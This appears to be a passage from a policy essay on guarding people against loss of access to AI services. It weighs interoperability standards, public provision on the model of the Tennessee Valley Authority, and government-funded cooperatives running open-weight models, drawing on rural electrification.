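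Requiring competing services to work with each other, known as interoperability, gives officials far less power to abuse. Since 2003, American mobile customers have been able to keep their number when they change carrier, so they can leave a bad one without having to give everyone they know a new number. For Belo, the payments firm that lost Claude for a day, a common format for conversation histories and connections to other software would have made moving to Gemini much easier. The state has to set the standard and punish companies that ignore it, but this doesn't give it a way to cut off a particular person.

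Open connections also let bad actors in. Facebook once allowed outside apps to collect data about a user's friends, and one app passed records of up to 87 million people to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Interoperability doesn't create suppliers either. If only one company could afford to train the best models, the translator would still have to use that company, even if she could take her history anywhere.

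Public provision creates a supplier. In the 1930s only about 10 per cent of rural Americans had electricity, because private companies saw little profit in serving farms (Fortune, 2026). When the federal government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority, the companies sued repeatedly and built "spite lines" whose only purpose was to block cooperatives. In 1939 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by 18 power companies, ruling that they had no legal right to be free from competition. The companies' franchises, like taxi medallions later, did not include a right to keep others out.

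Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who have long argued for publicly developed AI, see this sort of remedy as a serious alternative to ownership. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they do not oppose taking company stock, but think there are better ways to reach the senator's goals. The translator could use a public model if OpenAI and Anthropic both refused her. But if the public service drove out its competitors, the government could cut her off from the only model left.

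Rural electrification suggests a way around that. From the mid-1930s the government lent money to cooperatives, owned by the farmers they served, to build power lines. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had electricity. Officials could refuse a loan, but once a line was up they could not turn off a farmer's lights. A government could similarly lend cooperatives money to buy servers and run open-weight models. The members would need a public loan to start and another when the chips wore out, but in between they could run the machines without permission from the state or an AI company.
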